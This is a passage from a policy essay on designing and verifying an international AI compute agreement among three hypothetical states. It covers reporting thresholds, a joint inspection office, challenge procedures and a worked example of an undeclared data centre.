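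None of this shows what a government will sign. The respondents gave up nothing by favouring an international rule, and they were not asked whether foreigners should count chips in their country's data centres. Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues also found, in *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy*, that elites and citizens see international bodies differently in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States.

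Public opinion can also follow the government. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* describes an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments changed views of international bodies more than messages from the bodies themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. A government that dislikes an inspection clause could therefore turn a supportive public against it. Its treatment of earlier inspectors is better evidence of what it will accept than public opinion is.

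### The same duties or different ones

An agreement can give every state the same duties, put states into classes as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does, or base duties on the AI activity in each country. Classes favour whichever states are ahead when negotiators write the text, and China would almost certainly refuse to be put in the lower class. Duties based on activity are better because they fall on States A and B, which have the leading developers, and on any other country whose developers catch up.

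This option is weak because a country with no developers may have no duties, which makes its data centres a good place to hide a training run. Such countries should at least have to declare every data centre above a certain power capacity, even if no one trains models there.

Some proposals use tiers to restrict training as well as to require reports on it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals that would move all training above 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP to a joint international laboratory. One would also ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have made Larkspur's run of 3.9 × 10²⁵ illegal. A ban needs far more reliable verification than a duty to report, and including a ban in the first agreement would probably keep both leading powers from joining.

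Narrowing an agreement's scope can also make it easier to accept. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An agreement limited to data centres would miss some military AI, but few governments would let foreigners examine their weapons anyway.

### Who sets the threshold and who can change it

If the treaty fixes the compute threshold, changing it takes a new round of ratification, and by then better algorithms may have made the threshold far too high. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for members to review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year, and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. Revisions that frequent are realistic only if members let experts decide on them.

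The voting rule determines who controls those experts. Under consensus, State A or State B could block any change. Under a simple majority, states with no developers could impose rules on the two states that have developers. A change could instead require a majority of all members, including both A and B. Each of the two would still have a veto, but they could not change the rules on their own.

The default when members can't agree may matter more. The reporting threshold could halve every year unless members vote to stop it, going from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ and then 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is slower than the efficiency trend, but it doesn't depend on annual negotiations. Latecomers would object, because a falling threshold covers more of their developers each year. Training runs above the reporting threshold should therefore require only a short notice, with inspections reserved for runs above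 a higher threshold. The chemical weapons treaty already sets separate thresholds for reporting and inspection.

### Who receives the reports and who works there

The simplest arrangement is for A and B to report to each other. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes a coordinating group with subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity. The group would discuss incidents, but a similar body could receive declarations. Few people would see the secrets, and A and B could act quickly, but every other country would have to take their word for the results.

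A UN agency would include every country, but the United States has already rejected a global regulator. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The existing network doesn't include China, and a power to pause training would alarm both the US and Chinese governments.

A small joint office is a better compromise. Countries A and B would each supply a third of the inspectors, and other members would supply the rest. Only the office would see full declarations, but every member would receive its findings. It would work more slowly than a two-country arrangement, and more people could leak information. The office should pay its own staff, because UN inspectors in Iraq depended on governments that also wanted intelligence.

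Requiring every inspector to be independent of their government would exclude many qualified Chinese experts, because they work for institutions under Communist Party control. A more realistic rule would require technical competence, mixed teams and a written record that the other side can check.

### What stays secret

Members could share their full declarations with each other, file them only with the joint office, or exchange only answers to agreed questions. For the last option, Amodo suggests that the parties define narrow claims and keep model weights, training data and test questions to themselves.

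Automated checks are the best option for developers, and for any state that fears spying, but they only cover what someone thought to check for. A program that checks whether any declared training run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP would not flag an odd-looking job labelled "customer service", though an experienced inspector reading the full log might notice it.

The parties could routinely exchange narrow answers and keep the full logs sealed at the data centre for several years. Inspectors would open the logs only if a dispute justified it. Developers would have to trust the seals, and the office would learn about some violations late, but it would not lose the evidence.

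### Who may ask for a check

Routine visits avoid the embarrassment of accusing anyone, but states can disagree about what equal treatment means. Suppose State A has 50 large data centres, State B has 20, and State C, which has no leading developer, has two. If inspectors make two visits a year to each country, each site's annual chance of a visit is 4% in A, 10% in B and 100% in C. If every site instead has a 10% chance, A gets five visits a year, B gets two, and C gets one every five years.

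Giving each site the same chance of a visit is fairer to data centre owners and easier to defend. State A would complain that it receives most of the visits, but it also has most of the computing power.

Inspectors also need a way to respond to suspicions. If any member can demand an immediate visit, rivals may use the right to harass each other, or never dare to use it, as has happened with challenge inspections for chemical weapons. A gradual procedure is less dramatic, starting with a written question, then a request for records, and then a visit. A panel should be able to dismiss baseless requests, but it must not take so long that a state that is cheating can remove the evidence.

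A rule that lets any member raise a suspicion still favours A and B, which have intelligence services and satellites. The joint office should therefore be able to open a query itself, using commercial satellite images and other public information. Smaller members could then act on suspicions that they can't investigate alone.

### Whether findings may feed export controls

Before the September talks between Washington and Beijing, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), which reports the warning, argues for keeping the talks separate from economic competition.

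If State A may use whatever it learns, it gains a powerful way to punish violations, but State B's companies have a reason to declare less. Banning all use of the findings would protect those companies, but it would also remove the material penalties that, according to the officials Tokhi and colleagues surveyed, make compliance more likely.

The agreement can avoid this by setting its own penalties for proven violations, such as losing access to shared computing for a year. State A would also license the chips that members declare and allow to be inspected, giving up some of its export policy in exchange for better information.

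### What members get in return

Benefit sharing means giving states computing power, models, expertise or money in return for accepting duties. The survey by Verhaegen and colleagues suggests that officials care about these benefits, but the three states want different ones.

State B mainly wants a reliable supply of chips. State A is unlikely to offer this without inspections, because the chips would also help B catch up. The offer will become less valuable as B's own chips improve, so A would do better to make it early.

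State C may want computing time for its universities, trained evaluators and help after an AI incident. Even a modest donation of computing time needs some monitoring. If C's universities received 2,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, they could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 145 days. Other states can still grant the request, but the universities should follow the same reporting rules as everyone else.

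If State A's developer provides a model over the internet, it can cut State C off if relations worsen. If it hands over the weights, nobody can take them back, even if C breaks the agreement. A fixed-term contract for internet access, which only the joint office could suspend, would give C some security while the developer kept the weights.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a more modest offer in their draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances, while everyone kept access to current, safe AI applications. This would reassure countries that fear losing the access they have, but it would do much less for a country that has little now.

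Benefits can also make the agreement less legitimate. If C can get affordable AI only by admitting inspectors, its government may sign and still regard the inspections as coercion. Some help, such as training for evaluators, should therefore be available before a country joins. That training would also let C's officials judge the agreement for themselves.

### Joining, disputing and leaving

If State C joined before the others, it would take on duties while the leading developers had none. The agreement should therefore take effect only once both A and B have ratified it, although this lets either of them block it. Later members should be able to join by accepting the published duties. If existing members could set extra political conditions, they would control who gets the benefits.

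Disputes could go to a panel of one expert chosen by each side and a chair drawn from a list that all members approved in advance. Without such a list, a state could stall by rejecting every proposed chair. The panel would need a deadline, and the accused state would have to preserve evidence while the panel deliberated.

States that expect to pull ahead will want to be able to leave quickly. The nuclear treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In 90 days, a site with 100,000 chips could use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the threshold. Requiring a year's notice and a final count of chips would give the other members more time to react. A government wary of a permanent commitment might prefer a three-year agreement that members can renew, but a cheating member could stockpile chips and wait for it to expire.

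### What Chinese and Western experts could endorse

A paper by Shih and colleagues, published through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. A regime could combine human inspectors, technical proof that a computation followed the rules, and monitoring of the hardware, so that no single method has to be sufficient on its own.

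The paper also looks at how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. This may be its easiest idea to put into practice, since engineers can test a sensor together before their governments agree where to install it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also consider verification suitable for cooperation but warn that joint research between rivals has risks. Each side could learn about the other's chips or security, so the first tests should use ordinary equipment and invented data.

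Such preparation has support in Washington too. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the research centre where Dong works, describes both countries as converging on the importance of AI safety and calls for their governments to move quickly.

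Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding practical, mutually acceptable ones will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Their agreement shows that experts from both sides can describe the problem in the same terms, but the Chinese military or the US Commerce Department might still reject any particular sensor.

### An undeclared site in State C

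Suppose the three states must declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. State A's analysts notice a site in State C that draws 60 megawatts and appears in no declaration. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site could hold 40,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, together they could reach the threshold in 7.2 days.

This isn't yet evidence of a violation, because the site may never have trained a large model. In fact, 32,000 of the chips run a commercial chatbot. A developer from State B rented the other 8,000 for 20 days and trained a model with 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Neither State A nor the inspectors know this at the start.

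Under one-sided terms, State A receives all declarations, employs the inspectors and decides where they go. Its own data centres are exempt. It demands entry without showing State C the evidence, and State C agrees because it would otherwise lose its chip supply. Five days later, State A's inspectors are copying the operator's records. Within another three days, they conclude that the training run was legal.

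They have also learned that the customer came from State B. State A's export rules forbid this rental, so A makes the operator cancel the contract. C loses a customer who used a fifth of its chips, and B's developer loses its computing although it broke no rule of the agreement. A got a quick answer this time, but State B's government then tells its companies to rent through intermediaries, which will make A's next investigation harder.

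**Under reciprocal terms**, State A takes its power data to the joint office. A panel with members from all three states confirms that the site could cross the threshold. C sees the evidence, but A doesn't have to reveal secret sources if a commercial satellite image is enough. Within two days, and without waiting for the panel, C must seal the operator's logs and let inspectors attach a power meter. The whole query may take three weeks, long enough for the site to complete almost three runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

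C then hands over the operator's records for the last 90 days, with codes in place of customers' names. The site's capacity over that period was 3.6 million chip-days. The records show:

- 2,880,000 chip-days for the chatbot;
- 160,000 for the training run;
- 560,000 during which the rented section was supposedly idle.

A run at the threshold takes about 289,000 chip-days, so the "idle" time would be enough for almost two runs. The office can't settle the matter from the records alone, so it sends a mixed team. C may reject an individual inspector and cover unrelated equipment, but it must then offer other evidence.

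The inspectors count the chips and compare the operator's logs with the electricity company's meter. The site's power use dropped when the training run ended, as it should have if 8,000 chips went idle. The inspectors also sample the chatbot's traffic, because a tenth of the time attributed to it would be enough to hide a run just below the threshold. The office asks State B in confidence whether the customer continued the same run elsewhere. B says the customer didn't, and the office checks this against B's provider records.

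After three weeks, all members receive the same finding, that the inspectors detected no undeclared run above the threshold. Some doubt remains because they sampled only the chatbot's traffic. But C has kept its customer, and B's developers have less reason to hide their next contract.

| | One-sided terms | Reciprocal terms |
|---|---|---|
| **State A learns** | The customer's identity, the size of the run and how the site operates | The finding |
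| **State A reveals** | Nothing | Its evidence, and its own sites if someone queries them |
| **State A can refuse** | Any inspection at home | An inspector, or access to unrelated secrets if it offers other evidence |
| **State B learns** | That its developer has lost the chips | The finding |
| **State B reveals** | Its developer's run, without being asked | Provider records, to the joint office only |
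| **State B can refuse** | Nothing, because the records are in C | The same things as A |
| **State C learns** | Whatever A chooses to tell it | The evidence and the finding |
| **State C reveals** | Customer records and the layout of the site | Coded records and limited physical access |
| **State C can refuse** | Entry, if it is willing to lose its chips | The same things as A |

State A gives up the most under reciprocal terms. It gets a slower answer, never learns the customer's name, and must respond when B or C has doubts about a site in A. Suppose B asks about a data centre in A that also has 40,000 chips and does some military work. A run at the threshold would need only 8% of that site's capacity over 90 days. If A could exclude a tenth of the site as military, it could hide an entire run in that tenth. So A would have to move military work to separate buildings or accept some check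 on how much computing it excludes. Many American and Chinese officials would dislike both options.

### Would acceptable terms verify too little?

Each concession in the example protects someone's secrets, but most of the concessions could also help someone cheat. A weak agreement might even be worse than none if it made governments less watchful. States would find self-reporting easiest to accept, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers' reports don't replace outside verification.

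Soft verification terms can support a reporting agreement, but not a ban on a model that could give one side a decisive advantage. Suppose the checks have a 30% chance of catching a secret training run in any year. A state that hides one every year for five years has an 83% chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). That may be enough for a reporting agreement, since a state gains little by hiding one report. Under the ban, a single secret run could be enough to gain the advantage, and it would have a 70% chance of going undetected.

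Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that binding agreements with serious enforcement are possible now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes that each country improve its own rules in parallel. The Korea Times column also argues for starting smaller than a package deal, with each side seeing enough of the other's fears and safety work to stop suspicion from driving a reckless race.

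Parallel steps could help even without inspectors. The column cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release in the past year. If all ten began to do so, American officials could see the change, but they still couldn't tell whether the results were honest or what the companies had left out.

A first agreement can require little disclosure of secrets, modest penalties and few visits, but it should keep four terms that make later checks possible. Members must declare large data centres as well as training runs. Operators must preserve their logs once a query begins. The joint office must be able to ask about an undeclared site, and a state that refuses one kind of evidence must offer another. If A or B rejects any of these terms, the two can still exchange reports, but neither should relax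 its precautions because of those reports.

The agreement should also set dates for stronger checks and increase the benefits at the same time. For example, State A could license more chips for State B once both have completed a joint test of power meters and sealed logs. If the test fails or either side refuses to take part, A would delay the extra licences. Without such a link, the two states could easily stay at the first stage, as states have with the biological weapons treaty.
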